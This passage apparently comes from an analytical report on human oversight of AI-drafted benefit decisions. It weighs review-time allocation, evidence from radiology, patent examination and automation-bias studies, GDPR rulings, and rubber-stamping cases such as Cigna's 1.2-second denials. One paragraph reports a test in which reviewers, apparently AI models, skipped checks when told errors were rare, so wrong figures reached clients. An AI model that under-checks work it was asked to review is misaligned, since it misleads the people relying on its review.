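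This assumption favours thin review. Suppose instead that caseworkers spend the first 1.5 minutes of every check opening the claimant's file and finding the right page. A thin check then leaves only 18 seconds to compare that page with the draft. If a full six-minute check still catches 90% of errors, the thin check now catches 14%, or about 3 errors a day. Or suppose that the error is equally likely to be in any statement of the draft, and that the caseworker verifies statements one by one until the time runs out. With 30% of the time, the caseworker verifies 30% of the statements, and the office catches 5.4 errors a day. The office catches 10 only if caseworkers look first where errors are easiest to find.

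A random sample of 300 drafts contains 6 of the 20 errors on average, and full checks catch 5.4 of them. If the office can tell which drafts are risky, it can catch many more errors by checking those instead. If the 300 riskiest drafts contain 14 of the errors, full checks catch 12.6.

Thin blanket review is not always the worst choice. On the favourable curve it catches nearly twice as many errors as full checks of a random sample, but with 90 seconds of set-up it catches about half as many. The two methods catch the same number when set-up takes about 68 seconds. An office under a blanket mandate has good reason to ask the provider for software that opens the right page automatically. If that removed all 90 seconds, the same thin checks would catch 12 errors a day instead of 3, with no extra staff.

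Full checks catch 90% of the errors in the selected drafts, while thin checks on the favourable curve catch 50% of all errors. Tiering therefore catches more errors only if the selected drafts contain more than 0.50/0.90, or about 55%, of the total. In this office that means at least 12 of the 20 errors. If set-up takes 1.5 minutes, the threshold falls to 16%, which even 300 drafts chosen at random would meet.

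Bartolucci and Vivo derive a rule for dividing review time in which checks get longer as the risk of error rises, and drafts below a certain risk get no check. Applied to the favourable curve, with the same 14 errors in the riskiest 300 drafts, the rule gives those drafts 4.9 minutes each and the other 700 about half a minute. The office then catches 12.9 errors, slightly more than with tiering alone. A mandate that requires a look at every draft but lets the depth vary would therefore not reduce the number of errors this office catches. If each check needed 1.5 minutes of set-up, however, those half-minute looks would take five and a half hours a day and find no errors.

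A mandate that requires a check but doesn't specify how thorough it must be, like the Texas rule on medical records, permits cursory review but forbids leaving 700 drafts unopened. Whether that is a good rule depends on set-up time and on how well the office can predict errors, and legislators are unlikely to know either.

Missed errors can also return to the same reviewers as appeals. On the favourable curve, thin review misses ten errors a day. If all ten families appealed, and each appeal took the three hours that Nevada reports for a hearing decision, the appeals would take thirty hours, the office's entire daily capacity. This is an upper limit, since most families would probably not appeal. Even so, an office that counts only first reviews will underestimate its workload.

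### Can an office find the risky drafts?

The 55% break-even applies only at 30% coverage. An office that could fully check 20% of its drafts would need to find 41% of the errors among them to beat thin review on the same curve, and one that could check 40% would need 67%. Results from other fields give a rough idea of whether these targets are realistic.

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three language models translate 15,493 passages from Pali, the language of the oldest complete Buddhist canon, and tested ways of predicting which translations were badly wrong. A first risk ranking placed an estimated 40% of the major errors in the top fifth of translations and 63% in the top two fifths, narrowly missing the break-even both times. An improved score, based mainly on how unusual the source passage was, placed 61% in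 the top fifth, or 55% on passages that had not been used to tune it, and both figures exceed the break-even.

Stronger AI judges did even better. Reviewing the 10% of translations they rated worst caught 82% of the major errors in Metzger's calibration sample. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the sample deliberately included extra high-risk passages and the same three models decided which translations counted as errors. The judges' scores were still the best predictor when Metzger compared them with human labels. But every ranking left some major errors among the translations it rated safest. Of the 20% that the first ranking rated safest, 1.8% had major errors.

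A model's confidence can be a poor guide to which answers need review. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, then ranked the answers for review. When reviewers could check a fifth of the answers, ranking by the model's stated confidence left 79% of the wrong answers unreviewed, compared with 80% for random choice. Ranking by a score that compared each answer with its source left only 16% unreviewed in a version of the test where one answer in twenty was wrong. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a real office should expect a smaller benefit.

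How much reviewers must check depends heavily on what the software reports about its own output. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested document tasks modelled on regulated finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund or screening names against a list. When the tool gave no confidence for its answers, reviewers had no basis for skipping any and had to check them all. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they could check 49% and keep the remaining error rate within 1% in 17 of 20 test configurations. On summaries of real fund documents, however, stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct summaries from incorrect ones. The study is also small. Even if the benefits office could check only 49% of its 1,000 drafts, it would need 49 hours of reviewer time and has only 30.

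Targeting also helps more when the AI's quality varies more. In the simulations in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), which divided human labels among survey-like questions, a targeted method matched the accuracy of an even division with 18% to 23% fewer labels. Its advantage grew as the AI's quality differed more between questions. If the benefits software made errors evenly across kinds of draft, no ranking could do better than a random sample.

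Applicants could also exploit the ranking if they learn how it works. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a dishonest person can tell from a fixed threshold what will pass unchecked, and they suggest making part of the selection unpredictable. An office could reserve some of its 300 full checks for randomly chosen drafts, though it would then miss a few errors in the top tier.

### When some errors matter more

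So far every error has counted the same, but a family can lose its home if its benefit is wrongly ended, while a small underpayment may cost it a few euros. Suppose 4 of the day's 20 errors are wrongful terminations that each do 25 points of harm, and the other 16 are small underpayments that each do 1 point. The total harm is 116 points.

Suppose also that the risk score was trained mostly on underpayments, because they are more common. The 300 drafts it selects still contain 14 errors, but only one is a wrongful termination. The office could instead fully check all of the day's 120 terminations and use the remaining 180 checks on the riskiest of the other drafts. Suppose those 180 drafts contain 6 underpayments.

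| Use of the 1,800 minutes (illustrative) | Errors caught, of 20 | Harm prevented, of 116 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 minutes on every draft, favourable curve | 10.0 | 58 |
| 1.8 minutes on every draft, 1.5 minutes of set-up | 2.8 | 17 |
| Full checks of a random 300 | 5.4 | 31 |
| Full checks of the 300 likeliest to be wrong | 12.6 | 34 |
| Full checks of all terminations, then the likeliest 180 | 9.0 | 95 |

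Reviewing the drafts most likely to be wrong catches the most errors but prevents much less harm than thin review does on the favourable curve. Checking terminations first catches fewer errors than either approach but prevents by far the most harm. The break-even rule also works for harm. The 300 drafts most likely to be wrong contain 33% of the harm, well below the 55% needed to break even, while the selection that starts with terminations contains 91%.

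The 25 points are arbitrary, and people will disagree about how many underpayments equal one lost income. But the order of these three methods stays the same as long as a wrongful termination counts for more than about 3.4 underpayments.

Terminations are also easy to select for review, because anyone can see whether a draft ends a benefit, while predicting which drafts are wrong takes a good risk score. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's rule, the error probability at which a draft becomes worth checking is inversely proportional to the harm from missing the error. If a renewal is worth checking at a 5% chance of error, a termination with 25 times as much at stake is worth checking at 0.2%.

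Park and colleagues would also consider how easily a reviewer can correct the error and how long the check takes, ranking answers by risk × ease of repair × severity, divided by review time. On their benchmark, this ranking caught about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone and more of the ones with a clear correction, but it left more of the severe errors unreviewed because they were often the hardest to repair. It would suit a benefits office poorly, because a caseworker who cannot correct a doubtful termination can still stop the letter from going out.

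## How accuracy changes when reviewers have less time

Every figure for the imaginary benefits office depends on a guess about how many errors a caseworker finds in a given number of minutes. The closest real evidence comes from studies of radiologists, who search images for disease, and patent examiners, who search earlier inventions for reasons to refuse an application. Both do skilled checking under time pressure, and researchers can compare at least some of their decisions with an independent answer.

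### Radiologists at double speed

In a pilot study published in 2015, five fully qualified radiologists each reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their own normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. The group made 6 major misses in 60 reports at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (almost 27%).

A difference this large would seldom arise by chance (P = 0.032), but its true size is very uncertain. Even if the 60 reports in each group count as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points. One of the five radiologists missed fewer findings at the higher speed. The radiologists also had only a dozen scans to get used to an unfamiliar pace. Someone who works at that pace every day might adapt to it, or tire.

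Records of ordinary work cover far more scans but are harder to interpret. Medical Xpress' *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (2023) summarises a study of CT and MRI examinations at a large academic hospital between 2014 and early 2020. Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues matched each examination that had a diagnostic error with up to two error-free examinations of the same type by the same radiologist. The odds of an error were 1.27 times as high when shift volume was higher and 1.69 times as high at weekends. They were also 1.18 times as high when interpretation took *longer*.

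The last figure is more likely to reflect the difficulty of the scans than a benefit from reading faster, because difficult scans take longer and also produce more errors. The measure of time was also crude. The researchers counted the minutes since the radiologist had finished the previous report, so a phone call in between counted as reading time. Matching removes differences between radiologists but not differences between one radiologist's easy and hard scans. The study therefore does not show how accurately the same radiologist would have read a particular scan in less time.

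A 2022 review in the journal *Radiology* concluded that the evidence could not justify legal limits on radiologists' speed, workload or hours. According to the review, accuracy almost certainly falls at some point as work speeds up, but nobody knows where that point is. On chest X-rays, radiologists almost always notice an obvious cancer in a quarter of a second, but sometimes miss a subtle one even with unlimited time. The review also estimated that a radiologist who reads abdominal CT scans all day has about one second per image, or slightly less after interruptions. A legal minimum of even two seconds per image would therefore put ordinary practice in breach. In a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed, the patient's lawyer had presented half a second per image as a sign of carelessness.

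The review also gives reasons to doubt that faster readers are less accurate. Experts find abnormalities sooner than trainees do and make fewer errors. In one study, trainees' late detections in a search were more often false alarms than real findings. At a company that reads scans remotely, shifts with at least one error averaged 13 examinations an hour and shifts without errors averaged 11, but the standard deviation in each group was more than six, so the two groups' speeds overlapped widely.

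Most of these findings compare different people, or different moments in one search. An office whose queue has doubled needs to know whether the same reviewer does worse with half the time, and even a fast expert may. The review's only evidence on this is the small pilot and some laboratory tests with very short viewing times. Its argument is strong against any law that would define review depth as a fixed number of minutes, but much weaker against the claim that a given reviewer catches less when rushed.

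### Patent examiners who lose hours with each promotion

The US Patent Office has unintentionally run something close to an experiment on that claim. It allots examiners a number of hours per application and cuts those hours by about 10% to 15% each time an examiner moves up a pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. Their main analysis covers almost 1.2 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012.

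Under American law, a patent examiner who cannot set out a reason to refuse an application must grant it. To find a reason, the examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art. Showing that an invention is obvious takes especially long, because it can mean piecing together several documents that each cover only part of the invention. With less time, examiners can therefore be expected to grant more patents that they would have refused after a longer search.

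The table shows the hours allotted in one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest, and then the rise in the grant rate across all fields. GS-7 to GS-14 are federal pay grades.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
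| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted about 68% of all applications in the data, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Frakes and Wasserman also found that examiners with less time made fewer obviousness rejections and searched less, as measured by the share of prior art listed on each patent that came from the examiner rather than the applicant.

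A higher grant rate could mean that examiners made more mistakes, or that junior examiners had been refusing too many applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. The US patents that examiners granted after promotions that cut their time were less likely to be approved by the other two offices. Foreign approval is an imperfect test of validity, and the sample leaves out inventions that weren't submitted to all three offices, but the result suggests that the extra grants were of below-average quality.

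A simple correlation between hours and grants would have been much weaker evidence, for the same reason that the neuroradiology figures are hard to interpret. Senior examiners might be more lenient by temperament or get easier applications. Frakes and Wasserman compare each examiner with the same examiner's earlier record, which rules out fixed differences in temperament. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group roughly at random, so promoted examiners should not get easier ones. Examiners also reach each grade after different lengths of service, which lets Frakes and Wasserman estimate the effect of experience separately. Accounting for experience reduces the total rise from 18.6 points to 10.3 but leaves an increase at every step.

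The last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign decisions without a colleague's approval, and this weaker supervision could itself lead to more grants. But 14.8 of the 18.6 points, or 6.6 of the 10.3 after allowing for experience, appeared before examiners gained that freedom. Promotion might still change examiners in some other way, for instance by making them more confident. Even so, this is the best evidence available that cutting reviewers' time changes their decisions, and Naito cites it for the general claim that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time.

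The leniency depends on the rules of patent examination, which require almost no written justification for a grant but some for even a weak refusal. In the benefits office, a caseworker can approve a draft with a click but has to explain sending one back, so a shortage of time should also produce too many approvals. Hurried staff in a passenger data unit would instead drop too many matches, because dropping a match is their quicker option.

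### Errors too rare to expect

More time helps only if the reviewer keeps looking, and people tend to look less carefully for things they seldom find. In a 2005 study of simulated baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether the effect holds for professionals at work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at a hospital, keeping cancer rare at about 1% of the scans. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session of about three hours, in which half the images showed cancer, and missed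 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there. They may be right, but doctors may also try harder when they know someone is scoring them.

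Detection can be much worse for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection rose with the logarithm of how often a target appeared. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players in this study looked for 78 illegal items in a screening game. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

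*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications and separated two possible reasons for a miss: how well people can tell a target from a harmless item (sensitivity), and how much evidence they demand before reporting one (their criterion). When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, while their sensitivity hardly changed, which points to a cause other than poor attention. The criterion differed by 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a caseworker who notices an odd income figure and decides that it is probably fine.

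Laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments that gave people feedback on their accuracy after every trial, which few workplaces do. They also found signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Some experiments find no effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarity did not increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. In another experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own misses, which suggests that they had seen the target and pressed the wrong key out of habit.

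Giving people more time has not reliably improved their accuracy. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without time limits, though tasks with strict deadlines tend to be simpler. Wolfe's group tried forcing people to respond more slowly, along with six other methods. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that raised detection was an occasional burst of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, which also raised false alarms.

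In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the extra targets throughout the task instead. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a real target in 10% of trials. Mixing in 50 known targets, each followed by feedback, raised detection of the real ones about as much as a single burst did. But when there were two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often among the known ones. If the benefits office seeded its queue only with wrong household incomes, its caseworkers might get better at spotting those but not misapplied rules. Seeding may also add nothing to a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve on having two people read each scan.

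Because of the rare-target effect, reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves and errors become rarer, so each hour of checking under a blanket mandate achieves less. The total number of missed errors can still fall. At the miss rates Evans and colleagues found, reviewers would miss 60 cancers in 1,000 scans if half showed cancer, and three if 1% did. An office with better software is safer overall even though its reviewers perform worse, but it should not count on them to catch 90% of the remaining errors.

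### Experts who follow wrong advice

The baggage screeners and mammogram readers in these studies mostly worked without a suggested answer, whereas a caseworker checking an AI draft sees one and may be too ready to accept it (automation bias).

In one laboratory experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee MRI cases for a torn ligament, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without, at least two weeks apart. The readings without AI show what each clinician would have decided alone. With the AI, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and wrong diagnoses fell from roughly 1,000 to 290 in 8,000 readings. But in 132 of those 290 errors (45.5%), the clinician agreed with a wrong AI diagnosis on a case they had diagnosed correctly without it.

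The 45.5% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of a much smaller number of errors. The AI corrected 833 diagnoses and misled clinicians in 132. When the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone, the clinician switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis about 24% of the time. This rate is more useful for judging oversight, though a few clinicians would probably have changed their minds between the two rounds even without the AI.

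The researchers found automation bias at every level of expertise, including among nine senior specialists. They had shown all the participants examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely. When they interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, none believed the AI had misled them. An office therefore cannot find out by asking its reviewers how much they over-trust a system.

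Clinicians read cases faster even though nobody had imposed a time limit. Those without sports medicine training went from 16.1 seconds per case to 8.9, while the specialists barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.4. Some of the speedup surely came from greater efficiency, because the less experienced group also became far more accurate. But it also means a deployer cannot assume that reviewers will use all the time they have.

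Other research disagrees about how strongly automation bias affects professionals. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* reports that wrong suggestions impaired even the most experienced readers of mammograms. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four of the latter had experts doing tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that found bias had recruited online workers, who gain by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Some published estimates may therefore reflect the behavior of unmotivated online workers more than that of caseworkers. But a caseworker on the 900th draft of the day may not be much more motivated than they are.

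*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is one of very few experiments that vary time pressure and AI advice together. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38.

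In the experiment, experts gave up a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger under time pressure. If this holds elsewhere, time pressure worsens the consequences of over-trust but is not its main cause, and longer reviews would leave much of the problem in place. However, the experiment recorded only 38 such errors across both conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of time pressure, and the analysis of these errors was purely descriptive.

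Reviewers' beliefs about a system may affect accuracy more than the time they have. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which the drafts under review had an error rate of 30%. Reviewers who were told the true rate looked something up in all 40 reviews. Reviewers who were told the rate was 3% looked up nothing in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of their briefs, compared with none when reviewers knew the true rate. On the test's own assumptions, their trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later repairs. The reviewers appear to have been AI models, so the results are weak evidence about caseworkers, though people could plausibly also check less when they believe errors are rare.

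### What an extra minute buys

Together, the studies suggest that as reviewers get more time, detection rates rise quickly at first, then more slowly, and level off below 100%. The clearest evidence comes from chest X-rays. Radiologists miss more cancers when they see an image for one second or less than when they have four seconds or more, but in some experiments four seconds is about as good as unlimited time. Detection levels off below 100% because radiologists still miss some subtle cancers even with unlimited time.

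How soon extra time stops improving accuracy depends on the task. Patent examiners in artificial intelligence grant more applications when their allotment falls from 45 hours to less than 40, so extra time may still matter even at 45 hours. Before adjusting for experience, each hour lost in that field is associated with a rise of 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points in the grant rate, and the rise does not begin at any particular promotion. After adjusting for experience, the last two cuts in time look more harmful than the earlier ones, but the promotions that bring those cuts also reduce supervision. The patent data therefore give no sign of a level above which a manager can safely cut time.

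The favourable curve assumed for the benefits office is roughly consistent with the 2015 pilot. On that curve, halving the time for a check that misses 10% of errors would raise the miss rate to 32%. In the pilot, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 10% to 27%. The match is loose because the pilot counted misses per scan rather than per abnormality, and two points cannot establish the curve's shape.

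The assumed curve, on which a caseworker catches 90% of errors in six minutes and 99% in twelve, probably overstates the accuracy of long checks. Suppose instead that the caseworker would accept 30% of the errors however long the check lasted, because the draft looks right or because such errors almost never occur. A six-minute check would then catch 63% of errors and a twelve-minute check 69%. Doubling the staff to allow the longer checks would catch only about one more of the day's 20 errors. To catch the remaining 30%, the office would have to change what caseworkers expect or see. In the knee study, for instance, the researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis whenever it was more likely to mislead than to help would cut automation bias by 41.7%, with no instruction to read more slowly.

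An office could measure how its caseworkers' detection rate changes with the time allowed by seeding errors into drafts and randomly allowing two, six or twelve minutes for each check. This would be slow because the seeded errors would have to be infrequent. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are common (the rare-target effect), so frequent seeding would overstate the caseworkers' usual accuracy. At five seeded errors a day, the office would have 100 after four weeks, or about 33 for each time limit, which is too few to distinguish a detection rate of 63% from one of 69%.

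## Rubber-stamping and whether unrealistic mandates cause it

Seeded errors can also show whether caseworkers check at all, not just how well. A caseworker who catches only half of the mistakes in the queue has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing ten seeded errors in a row, so ten are enough to identify someone who opens nothing.

### Careful agreement and unread approval

Managers usually look at the override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers send back or change. Suppose 20 of the benefits office's 1,000 daily drafts are wrong. A careful caseworker who catches 18 of them and mistakenly returns 2 good ones has an override rate of 2%. A caseworker who returns every fiftieth draft unread has the same rate but catches, on average, less than one error a day.

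*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites European and British regulatory guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that an agency should repair or drop an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. Reviewers could also easily meet an override target by returning every fiftieth draft, whatever its quality.

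Short review times are better evidence of rubber-stamping. A log that shows two seconds per draft proves that nobody opened the claimant's file. Long review times prove little, but it helps to check whether times vary between cases, since a disputed termination ought to take longer than a routine renewal.

The most direct evidence of rubber-stamping comes from having caseworkers record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. The readings without AI in the knee study served the same purpose. Green mentions experiments in which recording a judgment first also improved decisions. This takes a lot of time because the caseworker has to decide the case from scratch, so an office could do it only for a small sample. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest a less time-consuming option, which is to have reviewers justify the decision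 in their own words in a separate field. A language model can fill in that field too, so written reasons are weaker evidence than they once were.

| Evidence | Careful reviewer, good drafts | Reviewer who signs unread | Reviewer who has time but over-trusts the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Low | Low | Low |
| Seeded errors caught | Most | Almost none | Some, mainly the implausible ones |
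| Time per draft | Near that of a competent check, longer for hard cases | Seconds, whatever the case | Can look normal |
| Own judgment recorded first | Seldom gives up a right answer | Little sign of work on the case | Often gives up a right answer for a wrong one |

An office that finds the pattern in the last column will gain little from hiring, because its reviewers already have the time.

### What the law accepts as involvement

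Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include cases where the person consents. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs a person involved in every such decision, so the article can work much like a blanket mandate even though it does not order anyone to check anything.

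Read literally, "solely" would let a company escape the rule by adding any person to the process. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 guidance, which says oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Dutch cases below, says the oversight must be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance sets no minimum time.

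In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The judges held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

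This test concerns how much the score influences the decision, not how careful the bank's staff are. A loan officer who thinks hard about every poor score and always agrees with it may draw on it as strongly as one who agrees without thinking. The ruling therefore does not distinguish rubber-stamping from justified agreement, and it does not define "strongly".

Dutch judges came closer to the distinction when Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. Software flagged the drivers, and Uber said that a specialist team then investigated and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The court of first instance accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. WageIndicator's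 *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown the work of its team in Kraków to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". (WageIndicator's closing summary gives the opposite result, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* confirms that the judges rejected the "human in the loop" defence.)

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the interview made real human intervention plausible. Nothing showed that Uber had contacted the other three drivers or let them give their side, so two signatures were not enough in their cases. An interview is sensible evidence to look for because it takes time and leaves a witness outside the company. It could still become a formality if companies learn that judges look for it.

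In companion rulings the same day, the court largely granted requests by drivers for Uber and for Ola, another ride-hailing company, to learn how the algorithms worked. But it limited the right to this information to fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The limit gives companies another reason to add a nominal reviewer, since having one might exempt them from the duty to explain as well as from Article 22.

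In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for suspending and closing drivers' accounts without human review between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." The fine also covers a failure to inform drivers properly. It is the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says its policies include human review and will appeal. The fine came about six years after more than 170 drivers complained, in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, the French data protection regulator.

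Since 5 February 2026, British law has instead permitted most solely automated decisions, which it defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and ask for human review. The rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same definition, but under those rules a legal effect makes a decision significant only if the effect is adverse.

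*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires a human reviewer to understand the system, consider the relevant data, have authority to change the result and act before it takes effect. These conditions apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

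Under this guidance, a benefits office that fully checks 300 drafts and releases the other 700 has made 700 solely automated decisions. It may do so openly if it provides the safeguards, so it has less reason to pretend that five caseworkers reviewed everything. The option is narrower for decisions that use health data, which need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Green also points out that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it.

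Guidance alone has not produced much human review so far. The ICO looked at more than 30 employers and found they often rely on recruitment software without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds and affidavits by the thousand

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that, according to internal records from the insurer Cigna, its doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. Claims that did not match went to a doctor in batches for denial. A former Cigna doctor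 said that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for common, low-cost procedures, that it sped up payment, and that no denial had prevented treatment because patients had already received their care. Those points concern the harm the denials did and do not suggest that the doctors read the claims. The 1.2-second figure does not measure reading time, because a doctor who signs fifty denials at once spends no time on any one of them. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over the system to proceed.

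The other case concerned home foreclosures and involved no AI. In many American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose, and an employee swears an affidavit about what the borrower owes. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a signing team at GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. He did not check whether the exhibits were attached, and he did not sign in front of a notary, although the documents stated that he had. At 10,000 documents a month, working full time on nothing else, he would have had about one minute for each.

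Employees of other large lenders gave similar testimony, and the press called the practice robo-signing. Maine's highest court described one of Stephan's affidavits as "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement covered other abuses as well as false affidavits.

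Lenders and their critics still disagree about how many people wrongly lost their homes. The lenders said the faults were mostly formal, because the borrowers had stopped paying. Federal regulators largely supported them in 2011, after examining about 2,800 files at 14 servicers and finding that the borrowers were generally far behind on their payments. The regulators also found some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for instance against borrowers with bankruptcy or military protection. An unread affidavit can be true, just as an unread draft can be correct, but courts were supposed to be able to rely on the signature to know which affidavits were true, and they could not do so when the signer had not read them.

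### Does the mandate cause the signature?

Critics of blanket mandates often see cases like these as the natural result of asking for more review than anyone has time to do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The duty needs more review time than the organisation has.
2. The organisation does not reduce the number of items.
3. A signature costs almost nothing, and outsiders cannot see the review behind it.
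4. Penalties fall on a missing signature.

Therefore signatures replace review.

Too little time and a queue that isn't shortened explain why checks become less thorough, but not why the benefits office's caseworkers would spend two seconds on a draft when they have 108. The argument must also assume that signing takes little effort and that the penalty is misplaced. Review times may help tell these causes apart. If lack of time were the whole explanation, reviewers would use all the time they had, so signing much faster than the queue requires means that someone is saving time or money.

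Cigna's doctors signed much faster, at 1.2 seconds per denial. Several doctors shared 300,000 denials over two months, which took 100 hours in total, less than one full-time doctor works in a month. Cigna could have afforded more review time. If a real review took five minutes and a doctor cost $150 an hour, the same denials would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 75 full-time doctors for the two months, at a cost of $3.75 million. That is a lot of doctors, but the cost is small for an insurer with annual revenue of about $180 billion. Cigna could also have denied fewer claims. It seems to have been saving money, and the duty was unrealistic only for the number of doctors it chose to assign.

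GMAC's case fits the argument better, because Stephan had only a minute for each document. Regulators also found that servicers had not hired enough foreclosure staff to handle the rise in volume. But GMAC could have hired more people. If a proper check took 20 minutes, 10,000 documents a month would have needed about 20 full-time employees. A Florida court had also sanctioned the company in 2006, before the wave of foreclosures, for an affidavit whose signer had not verified it. The wave therefore cannot have started the practice, though it probably made it worse.

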